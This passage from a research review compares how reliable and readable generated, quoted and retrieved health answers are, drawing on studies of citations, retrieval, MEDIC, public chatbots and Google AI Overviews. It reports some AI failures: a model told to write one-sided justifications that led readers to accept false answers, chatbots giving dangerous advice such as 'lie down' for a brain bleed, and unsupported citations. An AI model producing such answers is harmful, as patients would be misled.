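| Quoted | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$, and $u$ contains every quote word for word | Join marked quotations with a few words of its own |
| Paraphrased | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ | Reword the quotes without adding or removing information |
| Entailed | $Q \Rightarrow u$ | Reword, leave things out and draw conclusions |
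| Abstractive | $Q \Rightarrow$ the cited claims in $u$ | Also add claims that have no citation |

A featured snippet is extractive. T5-large's closed-book explanations in CHARD were abstractive, with no citations at all.

An entailed answer only has to follow from its source, so it can leave out important information. "Take two tablets up to four times a day" follows from the painkiller leaflet described earlier, even though it omits the warning about acetaminophen. A paraphrased answer must keep everything in the quotes it cites, but the system may never have selected the warning as a quote. Quoted answers must also not misrepresent the original context of the quotes. Google's list of seizure advice without the "do not" fails this requirement, but a program that only matches strings of text would not detect the problem.

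### One question, two answers

One medical question in the study was "How often should I check my blood sugar if I have diabetes?" The quoted answer is made up of nine quotations from WebMD, a health website for the public. Some cover testing as often as the doctor advises, pricking a finger with "a tiny needle", putting the blood on a test strip and reading the result from a handheld device. The rest cover keeping a record, a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes, and the A1c test, which shows average blood sugar over two to three months. The patient should have that test at least twice a year, or as often as the doctor recommends.

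The entailed answer covers most of this in four sentences and 68 words, compared with 143 words in the quoted version. It leaves out the test strip, the five-minute interval and the doctor's role in deciding how often to do the A1c test.

The entailed answer is shorter than the quoted one, but probably not easier to read. The Flesch–Kincaid formula puts the quoted answer at grade 6.9 and the entailed one at grade 12.2 (the calculation isn't in the paper). GPT-4 wrote both answers. In the entailed one, it dropped "gadget" and "tiny needle" and added "additionally", "alternatively" and "consultations". The researchers had asked it for a more concise answer but hadn't asked for plainer language.

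The entailed answer also breaks its own rule slightly. Its first sentence mentions a blood glucose meter, but the three quotes it cites cover only how often to test and the finger prick. The quote about the handheld device is two places further down the list. This wouldn't harm a patient, but it shows how easily a sentence that merges several quotes can lack the right citation.

### What readers gained and lost

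The researchers used 480 questions from four sets: ordinary Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and consumer medical questions with passages from WebMD. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer to each question, then rewrote it into the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions, so every version started from the same quotes. For comparison, they also had GPT-4 answer without sources, then used Google software to find citations. They also tested Google's Gemini as it worked in August and September 2024.

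Thirty-one workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 3. They also judged whether the citations for a sentence supported everything in it, and the researchers timed them.

| System | Average words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
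| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4, citations found afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of failures among all sentences. Among only the sentences that needed a citation, the paper's figure for Gemini is 15.0%.

Perceived usefulness rose as the answers copied less from their sources. Worledge and colleagues report a gain of over 200% from the extractive answers to GPT-4's unsourced ones. That can't be a percentage of the raw ratings, because even a rise from 1 to 3 is only 200%. The ranking of the systems is therefore easier to interpret than the size of the gain.

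Workers also took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, although the two should contain the same information. In both cases the reader has to make sure that the context doesn't change the meaning, but a paraphrase also has to be compared with the original wording. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote before citations were found for them took about three times as long to check as quoted ones.

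Sentences without full support were also easier to spot in the quoted answers. Of these quoted sentences, 68% had no citation, which a reader can see immediately. Among entailed sentences without full support, 67% had citations that supported part of the sentence, and a reader would have to read the citations to notice the gap.

For the medical questions, paraphrased answers were no more useful than quoted ones. Usefulness improved at the entailed point, where GPT-4 could first cut material. Of the 129 quoted medical answers the researchers reviewed, 104 already had the top usefulness rating. Twenty of the other 25 were too long, and none of the 25 had an unsuitable style. Paraphrasing did help with the third-grader questions, where 72% of the weaker quoted answers had an unsuitable style.

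This is probably because WebMD already writes for the public, so rewording it had little benefit. If a national health library also writes for the public, a system that draws on it mostly needs to shorten the text, though shortening can remove a warning.

These ratings measure how useful an answer seemed, not whether it was correct. The workers weren't medical experts, and the researchers assumed that the sources were trustworthy. The researchers concluded that none of the five points produced answers that were both very useful and easy to check. They suggested mixing the points within one answer, but didn't test this. For the painkiller leaflet, a system could quote the dose and the warning exactly and explain in its own words how the drug works.

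### Do exact quotes support the claims beside them?

A quotation can be exact and still fail to support the sentence it accompanies. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often this happens with 14 recent models. The test concerned clinicians rather than patients, and a language model wrote its 222 questions in the style of nurses and other care staff. The sources were four US guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes.

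Every model received the same guideline sections and instructions to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short, exact quote attached to each claim. Software compared the quotes with the guidelines, allowing for small differences in formatting. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether the quotes supported every point in the claim. If they didn't, it searched the same sections for the missing evidence. The table shows results for six of the models, with each figure given as a share of that model's claims.

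| Model | Had an exact quote | Quotes fully supported the claim | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% and partly supported nearly all the rest. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended telling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. A busy reader who saw the matching dose could assume the quote covered the timing too.

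The search raised Opus 5's figure to 85.1%, so most of the missing evidence was in the text the model had read. Its main fault was choosing quotes poorly rather than making things up. The 85.1% may be slightly too high, because DeepSeek both found the extra passage and judged it sufficient, while the software only confirmed that the passage was in the guideline.

The instructions were part of the problem because they asked for short quotes. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for quotes that support every point of the claim, Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5 mini from 78.3% to 88.6%. This better support again gave readers more to read, as quotes across all the models became about 27% longer.

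Shorter sentences might help with both sourcing and readability. More than half of the Opus 5 claims with quotes had at least 35 words, and the quotes fully supported 28% of these, compared with 59% of claims under 25 words. A sentence that makes one point needs only one quote and is usually easier for a patient to read. Length isn't the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 5 on short, medium and long claims.

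The percentages are less certain than they appear in the table. Opus 5 scored about 43% in two repeat runs, so 37.1% was its worst result under the original instructions. Two of the researchers checked 70 of DeepSeek's judgements by hand and agreed with about 90% of them. The questions also favored the models, because each came from a guideline section that contained the answer. All these figures measure faithfulness to the guidelines, not medical accuracy.

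### Do supporting passages help people catch mistakes?

Quotes from a source protect a patient only if someone reads them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how people check AI-generated answers, using science news rather than medical text. They gave 162 members of the public three articles about threatened animals and 15 answers based on them, covering details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were deliberately false.

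Each participant had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or a language model's explanation of the answer. The first three rows of the table are the study's averages, and the last row is an estimate based on them.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
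| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

To make the estimate, let $w$ be the share of false answers that people accepted. Accepting a true answer raises both the rate of correct judgements $c$ and the rate of acceptance $a$. Accepting a false answer raises only $a$, and rejecting one raises only $c$. Since 30% of the answers were false,

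$$c - a = 0.3(1-w) - 0.3w \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{c-a}{0.3}\right)$$

For the explanations, $c - a$ is $0.808 - 0.865 = -0.057$, which gives a $w$ of about 0.60.

People who read the explanations accepted nearly every answer, true or false, and Irons and colleagues confirm that they were significantly worse at catching false ones. Overall accuracy did not reveal this problem because it did not differ significantly between the groups. For a patient, believing a false statement about a drug will often be more dangerous than doubting a true one.

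The explanations in this study were unusually one-sided because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, though it sometimes objected. Explanations that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm. Participants who read explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other two groups).

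Retrieved paragraphs were a good compromise for simple answers. When an answer combined several facts, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people given retrieved paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Medical explanations usually combine several facts, so a link to the whole page is worth including with a quote.

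Real patients would probably catch fewer errors than these participants, who knew that checking was their task. The researchers also excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting text.

### Does supplying more text restrain a model?

Developers can try to restrict what the model writes if patients can't be relied on to check it. The most common approach is to give the model definitions or passages, but this influences what it writes without really restricting it.

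Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, wanted models to explain background that scientific abstracts leave out. They built CELLS, a dataset of 62,886 abstracts paired with summaries for the public, and fine-tuned BART on it in several ways. In one version, software picked three key phrases from the abstract and added their Wikipedia definitions to the text that BART received. Another version used definitions from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary. A third searched 21 million short Wikipedia passages and combined the five best matches:

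$$p(t \mid s) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid s)\, p(t \mid s, z)$$

Here $s$ is the abstract, $z$ is a retrieved passage and $t$ is the summary. A passage that matches the abstract poorly has a low $p(z \mid s)$ and so little influence on the summary. But the formula doesn't make the model keep to the passage or record the source of each sentence, so a reader can't check the added explanation as they could a quotation.

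Twelve people without biomedical training rated some of the summaries. Of the two BART versions they saw, the one with Wikipedia definitions was easier to understand than the one with retrieved passages but added less relevant information. They saw summaries of only four texts, so this is weak evidence of a trade-off. Definitions can also be wrong, as Evgin and colleagues found when their software looked up the wrong Wikipedia article.

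*Retrieve, Generate, Evaluate* (Buhnila, Sinha and Constant, 2024) mainly restricted the length of explanations. Small models had 25 or 50 tokens to explain a French medical term, for example by describing rhizarthrosis as arthrosis of the thumb. The study tested BARThez, a French relative of BART made for summarizing, and BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, each with and without extracts from French Wikipedia. Linguists judged 50 explanations from each setup, and the table shows how many were fully correct before any fine-tuning.

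| Model and limit | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| BARThez, 25 tokens | 0% | 42% |
| BARThez, 50 tokens | 0% | 46% |
| BioMistral, 25 tokens | 68% | 82% |
| BioMistral, 50 tokens | 94% | 88% |

BARThez could only summarize, so without a passage it mostly repeated the instructions. BioMistral could already explain most of the terms without one. Buhnila and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may cause a model to make errors about facts it would otherwise get right, but the drop from 94% to 88% is only three explanations out of 50 and could be due to chance.

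The search method made a much bigger difference. The retrieval results in the table come from a general French model that matched terms with passages. When the researchers replaced it with a medical model, none of BARThez's answers were correct.

Fine-tuning BioMistral on existing explanations also made its answers harder to read at the 50-token limit without retrieval. Their readability score worsened from 1.10 to 1.50, on a scale where 1 is best and 3 is worst, because the training examples were full of medical terms. The judges were linguists, so their scores for medical correctness should be read with some caution.

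### Assembling the answer from extracted parts

A stricter design doesn't let the model write the final text. Researchers at Amazon and Stanford built one for prescription directions, which tell patients how to take a medicine. According to Stanford University (2025), they first tried standard language models on Amazon Pharmacy data, but these made more errors than the rule-based methods pharmacies already used.

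Their system, MEDIC, relies on the fact that most directions have the same few parts. "Take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain" has a verb, a dose, a route, a frequency and a reason. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe how it works:

1. Rules put the doctor's abbreviations and jargon into a standard form.
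2. A small language model labels the parts of the direction.
3. Pharmacy rules assemble the parts into a sentence, using a database of medicines.

MEDIC produces no direction if the parts conflict with the database, a part has more than one value, or something essential is missing, such as the frequency. A pharmacy technician then has to write the direction without a suggestion.

The researchers compared MEDIC with a T5 model they had fine-tuned on 1.5 million pairs of doctors' directions and pharmacists' approved versions. Human reviewers examined the output for 1,200 prescriptions and counted potential near misses, meaning errors that a pharmacist would have to catch before the medicine reached the patient. T5 produced 1.51 times as many as MEDIC (95% interval 1.03 to 2.31). But on the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC gave an answer, T5 produced 0.58 times as many as MEDIC (0.33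 to 0.92).

For every 100 such errors MEDIC made, T5 made 151, with 58 on the prescriptions that MEDIC answered and 93 on the fifth or so that it declined. T5 therefore made fewer of these errors than MEDIC on the prescriptions that both answered, but more overall because it also answered cases it should have declined. If T5 had declined whenever MEDIC did, it would have made fewer errors than either system actually made. T5's confidence scores couldn't be used to decide when it should decline, because they were misleadingly high on the hard cases.

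The intervals are wide, so the split is approximate. T5 needed far more real data than MEDIC, which was trained on 1,000 expert-labeled directions and artificial variations on them. Reviewers found very few clinically severe errors from either system and no significant difference between them.

Pais and colleagues also tested a 2023 version of Claude with up to ten worked examples in its prompt. Its best setup produced 4.38 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC (3.13 to 6.64). One direction added a bedtime dose of insulin that could have been lethal. Current models are much better, so the ratio mainly shows how an unrestricted model performed at the time.

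Automatic scores would not have shown most of this. T5 scored slightly higher than MEDIC on overlap with the pharmacists' wording. The researchers point out that a direction can score well even with "every 12 hours" instead of "every 4 hours", which could be a serious error.

When Amazon Pharmacy began using MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%) compared with its previous system. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Technicians could also edit MEDIC's suggestions, and pharmacists checked the final directions, but a patient using a chatbot doesn't have these checks.

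This approach would be hard to extend to a whole medical explanation, because an account of why chemotherapy seldom helps with thyroid cancer doesn't have five standard parts. Even among prescriptions, the study left out directions with more than one dose or schedule, such as one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime. These directions are under 2% of the total but riskier. Software could still assemble the dose and frequency within a longer answer while a model wrote the rest.

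The researchers had no patient feedback on the directions, so they measured errors in the pharmacy, not whether people took their medicines correctly. In *Using AI to improve medication safety*, a comment in the same journal, Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) accept that language models can turn pharmacy jargon into plain English, but argue that reducing patients' medication errors will take more than that.

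## Do current models change the comparison?

CHARD's accuracy ranking probably no longer holds for the best general-purpose models. When researchers asked search engines and language models yes-or-no health questions, the larger models were usually right more often than the search engines. In another test, surgeons reviewed 110 answers that public chatbots gave in May 2026 and flagged none as high-risk. But people who consulted a model about a hypothetical illness did worse than people who used a search engine or another source they would normally use. The public chatbots' answers also scored as much harder to read than patient materials should be.

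None of these studies repeats CHARD's experiment with a current model or compares its output with passages copied from a national health library. The evidence that copying no longer has an advantage comes from comparisons with ordinary web search.

### Search engines against language models

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, tested four search engines and seven language models on the same 150 questions. The questions came from a research competition on health misinformation, whose organizers based the yes-or-no answers on current medical practice. One third of the questions were about COVID-19.

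To score the search engines, software took the top 20 results for each question and found the most relevant passage on each page. GPT-3 then classified each passage as a yes, a no or no answer. Between 50% and 70% of the results gave the correct answer, compared with about 80% of the language models' replies. Most of the remaining results gave no clear answer. Among the pages that did give one, 80% to 90% were right.

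That makes the two methods look about equal, but the researchers also simulated a person who reads down the results and accepts the first clear yes or no. This person looked at two pages or fewer on average and made fewer correct decisions than the language models. A more careful simulated person, who took the majority of three answers, read about five pages and did no better.

A score of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because tossing a coin would get half of the questions right. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, then

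$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.8 \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 0.6$$

Real models don't guess at random, but the calculation shows how easy it is to answer yes-or-no questions correctly by chance. CHARD's T5-large had to name the drugs for excessive sweating, and guessing yes or no can't produce an answer like "glycopyrrolate".

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The researchers asked each question by itself, with a prompt for a non-expert, and with an "expert" prompt that seemed to steer the model toward reputable sources. These are the shares of correct answers for five of the models on the 50 questions from 2022:

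| Model | Question alone | Non-expert prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 | 56% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 76% | 48% | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 86% | 88% |

Each question is worth two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. But FlanT5, a relative of CHARD's best model, barely beat chance when given only the question. GPT-4 was much more consistent, though it fell to 68% on the 2021 questions even with the expert prompt. Few patients would think to write an expert prompt, so Fernández-Pichel and colleagues suggest that developers add that context automatically.

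The gap between small and large models also appeared in *MedLM*, where doctors rated answers to patients' questions. They considered the large GPT models more factually reliable than the human-written reference answers, and found more hallucinations in the small fine-tuned models, such as T5 calling fever a rare condition. The doctors saw only five questions, so this is weak evidence by itself. Still, CHARD's accuracy result was probably due as much to the use of small models as to the text being generated.

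In each set of 50 questions, every language model answered the same one to three incorrectly. The most common error was contradicting the medical consensus. For example, GPT-4 suggested that evening primrose oil may help with eczema. In other cases, the models misinterpreted the question. When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, they warned against swallowing it, but the official answer was yes, because bleach disinfects surfaces. This counts as an error, although the warning would not harm a patient.

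Search engines also did badly on the questions the models got wrong. On average, 60% of the top ten results were correct across the 2022 set, but only 4% were correct for those questions. A patient who distrusted the chatbot's answer to one of them and searched the web instead would probably have found the same mistake.

### Does retrieval still help?

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also gave five of the models passages from Google's results. The weakest, text-davinci-002, improved from 36% to more than 70% on the 2021 questions with the expert prompt. The stronger models gained less, and few of the differences were statistically significant. On the COVID-19 questions, four of the five models did worse with the passages.

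The quality of the passages explains much of this. In a further test, each model received three passages per question. The models hardly ever failed when all three supported the correct answer, but accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the questions from 2020 and 2021. Questions that attract wrong passages may also be harder, so the passages may not account for the whole drop. Still, retrieval from the open web can make a good model less accurate, which is a strong argument for a curated source.

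Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, tested retrieval from 300 guidelines by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). They split the guidelines, which average over 9,600 words each, into 10,195 passages. Their system ranked the right passage first for 81% of 7,901 test queries and in the top ten for 99.1%.

With the retrieved passages, the faithfulness score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose by 64.7 percentage points, from about 35% to 99.5%. Without them, the model's answers could easily include true statements that the guidelines don't mention, so the lower score doesn't mean that two-thirds of its statements were false.

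Seven experts also judged the answers. They rated GPT-4.1 with retrieval, which had an almost perfect faithfulness score, as 98.7% accurate, but still flagged an average of one unsafe response each, compared with three for o4-mini. The system was for health professionals, and a patient might misunderstand an answer that a doctor would read correctly.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval for patients after surgery

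The most useful comparison for patients is a July 2026 Mayo Clinic study by Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four arrangements: the ordinary model given only the question, a version fine-tuned on 450 expert-written questions and answers, a version that retrieved passages from about 360 pages of patient education material, and a version that combined fine-tuning with retrieval.

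The test had 100 routine questions about recovery, 20 about emergencies and 30 unrelated to surgery, which the systems were supposed to decline. Three clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the majority decided whether an answer was correct.

| | Ordinary model | Fine-tuned | With retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on routine and emergency questions | 85.0% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
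| Declined unrelated questions | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Reading grade, routine questions | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 10.5 |
| Average words, routine questions | 609 | 123 | 137 | 181 |

Only the combined system was significantly more accurate than the ordinary model on the first row, and the differences among the three enhanced systems could be due to chance.

The totals also conceal how many answers changed. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the retrieval system got right and $c$ the number that only the ordinary model got right. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.0, which is $b/c$, and the retrieval system had 110 correct answers to the ordinary model's 102:

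$$\frac{b}{c} = 2 \quad\text{and}\quad b - c = 8 \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = 16,\; c = 8$$

Retrieval therefore corrected 16 of the ordinary model's 18 errors but introduced eight new ones. The same calculation works for the other systems, with results rounded to whole questions.

| System | Errors corrected | New errors | Total errors (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 16 | 9 | 11 |
| With retrieval | 16 | 8 | 10 |
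| Both | 17 | 3 | 4 |

These counts aren't in the paper, but they agree with its totals and confidence intervals. They suggest that the main benefit of combining the methods was fewer new errors, since each method alone fixed nearly all of the ordinary model's errors. The cause of the new errors is unclear. A retrieved passage may have led the model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given, or the much shorter answers may have left out a point the clinicians wanted.

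The test favored the enhanced systems. The researchers based the reference answers on the same material they used for fine-tuning and retrieval. They also included all 50 emergency and unrelated questions, word for word, in the validation set they used to choose settings. Some of the accuracy on emergencies probably reflects scripted safety instructions, as Prabha and colleagues acknowledge.

The safety result is even less informative. The ordinary model answered all 30 unrelated questions because, unlike the other systems, it had no instructions to decline them. The paper counts those 30 answers as errors in its overall accuracy figures, which are 68% for the ordinary model and 97.3% for the combined system. Leaving out the unrelated questions gives a fairer comparison of 85% and 96.7%.

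Retrieval alone made the answers to routine questions almost two school grades harder to read. The combined system matched the ordinary model's grade level, was more accurate, and used less than a third as many words. This is evidence that improving accuracy doesn't have to reduce readability, though the combined system's answers, at grade 10.5, were still well above the sixth to eighth grade level that US health organizations recommend. No patients took part, so the study can't show which answers they would have understood best.

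### How accurate are the public chatbots of 2026?

Most patients use a public chatbot that doesn't draw on a hospital's own documents. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five of these chatbots on May 28 and 29, 2026. The chatbots' websites labeled them as ChatGPT (5.5-thinking), Gemini (3.5-flash), Grok (4.3), DeepSeek (v4) and Qwen (3.7-max). Each chatbot answered 22 questions about blood vessel disease and preparation for surgery, such as whether to stop taking aspirin before an operation. The researchers left web search off and kept the first answer to each question.

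Two vascular surgeons scored the answers, and a more senior surgeon settled the final scores. Of the 110 answers, 107 got the highest mark for agreement with clinical guidelines, and none met the researchers' criteria for high clinical risk. This is a big change from CHARD, where a closed-book model listed epilepsy drugs as a treatment for sweating.

Even if the answers were independent, finding no high-risk answers in 110 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%, or one in 37, so the result doesn't prove that the chatbots are safe. The questions were also clear and well informed, because the researchers derived them from guidelines. Zhong and colleagues devised the guideline and risk scales themselves, and they caution that scores so close to the top or bottom of a scale can't establish whether the answers were clinically sufficient.

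The answers did much worse on readability. None of them met the targets of all six readability formulas, and even DeepSeek's, the most readable set, averaged grade 11.5 on Flesch–Kincaid. In CHARD, people judged the generated text less accurate but more readable than the copied text. Four years later, the surgeons rated generated answers highly accurate, but the answers were hard to read according to the formulas. Some of this contrast comes from the tasks, since T5-large wrote about a dozen words per explanation and modern chatbots write full replies. A patient can also ask a chatbot to use simpler words, which the test didn't allow.

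The answers rarely gave readers a way to check them. The researchers gave one point each for an author, sources, a date and a disclosure of interests. The best chatbot averaged 1.00 out of 4. Turning on web search would probably have raised the score for sources.

Chatbots have also received high accuracy ratings for answers in Chinese. In *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, pediatric chest surgeons rated five chatbots' answers to 30 questions about pectus excavatum, a sunken breastbone. Every chatbot averaged above 4.9 out of 6 for accuracy, with Claude highest at 5.39.

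### Can software find the remaining errors?

As errors become rarer, researchers need more answers to measure them, and doctors don't have time to read thousands. A common solution is to split each answer into claims, retrieve evidence for each one and have a language model check the claim against that evidence. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the judgement of clinicians who had marked false statements in answers about mental health and pregnancy.

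In a subset that five clinicians had double-checked, GPT-5.4 with the best retrieval method caught only 25.6% of the errors by finding evidence against the claim. Also counting claims with missing or conflicting evidence as wrong raised the share to 55.8%, but more than half of the flagged claims were then correct. On SciFact, a standard set of scientific claims written by experts, the same system caught 81.4% of the false claims by finding contrary evidence.

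Claims are often hard to check because the evidence takes a different form. An answer might say that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the retrieved passage gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. The checker then needs the patient's weight to compare the two. In other cases no passage in the collection covers the claim, and neither a bigger model nor a wider search fixed the problem.

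An automatic score can miss errors and make a medical chatbot look more accurate than it is. A model that checks its own answer against retrieved text could miss the same errors, so a final retrieval step is a weak safeguard for patients.

### What happens when people use these models?

The tests so far gave the models complete, well-written questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models with real users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance.

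When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of people using a model, which means about 47% of the control group succeeded if a third of the people using a model did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, and people did about equally badly at this with or without a model.

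Much of the loss happened before the model gave its advice. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, and people then had trouble picking it out from the other suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% of conditions correct.

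The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a user in the UK was given Australia's emergency number.

Retrieval didn't prevent these problems. The researchers included Command R+ to represent models that search the web, and its users also did worse than the control group at naming conditions. A retrieval system can only base its searches on the details the patient provides.

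All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The task was also harder than having a known condition explained, because participants had to work out what was wrong. But the study shows the risk of judging a patient-facing system by its answers to questions that already include all the relevant details. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, a cheaper test that many developers use. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the real participants' results.

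### Snippets and AI Overviews on the same page

Google now often shows a retrieved answer and a generated one on the same results page. Hu and colleagues audited searches about pregnancy and baby care, found 322 result pages with both a featured snippet and an AI Overview, and compared the answers by hand.

| | Featured snippets | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant to the question | 88.7% | 96.6% |
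| Advised seeing a health professional | 7% | 11% |
| Citations to low-credibility sites | 9% | 17% |

These figures cover all the snippets and AI Overviews in the audit, including those that appeared alone. The last row covers only the websites that appeared most often, and "low-credibility" means shops and social media.

The generated answers were more relevant, as expected, since they can address the exact question. They also cited weak sources more often. For both, nearly half of the citations were to sites of low or medium credibility, with commercial health media and Wikipedia counted as medium. Few answers advised seeing a professional, but this is hard to interpret because there is no standard for which questions need that advice. A question about medicine in pregnancy usually does, but one about when babies get their first teeth may not.

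The two answers were inconsistent on 32.3% of the pages that had both. In 18.7% of the pairs they gave different numbers, and in 11.8% they differed in some other way, such as the conditions attached to the advice. The answers contradicted each other directly in only 1.8%, about six pairs, including one about whether feta cheese is safe in pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, bacteria that can cause a miscarriage. The answers disagreed most often on questions beginning with "when", giving different numbers in 57.4% of pairs.

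People who read only the highlighted text would have seen more disagreement, since those parts were inconsistent in 40.7% of pairs.

Disagreement doesn't show which answer was wrong. The researchers compared the answers with each other and not with medical evidence. If $s$ is the share of these snippets that were wrong and $o$ the share of AI Overviews, a direct contradiction requires at least one error, so

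$$s + o \ge 1.8\%$$

The other mismatches do not necessarily raise this minimum, because two reputable pages can give different but reasonable ranges for how long baby acne lasts. A snippet and an AI Overview that agree can also both be wrong, especially if they draw on the same page.

Google appears to hold back some of its worse summaries. The researchers found 157 AI Overviews that Google had hidden from users but left in the code of result pages. About 16% of these had low relevance, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Only 31% were consistent with the snippet on the same page, compared with about two-thirds of the visible ones. Many of the hidden summaries contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. The scores of the visible summaries therefore depend partly on this filtering.

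Hu and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a question changes the answer, as it did for the snippets on coffee and blood pressure. They asked each of 157 yes-or-no questions in three forms, one neutral, one asking "is it safe" and one asking "is it unsafe". For 118 of the questions, all three forms produced an AI Overview. The tone of these summaries didn't differ significantly with the wording, but the result was close to the usual threshold ($p = 0.08$), so a small effect is possible. Only eight questions produced a snippet in all three forms, too few for a comparison.

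In January 2026 the Guardian reported misleading health advice in AI Overviews, and Google replied that the Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. The audit can't confirm or refute that. Even if Google is right, this is a low standard for medical advice, because one featured snippet left "do not" off a list of things not to do during a seizure and so presented them as first aid.
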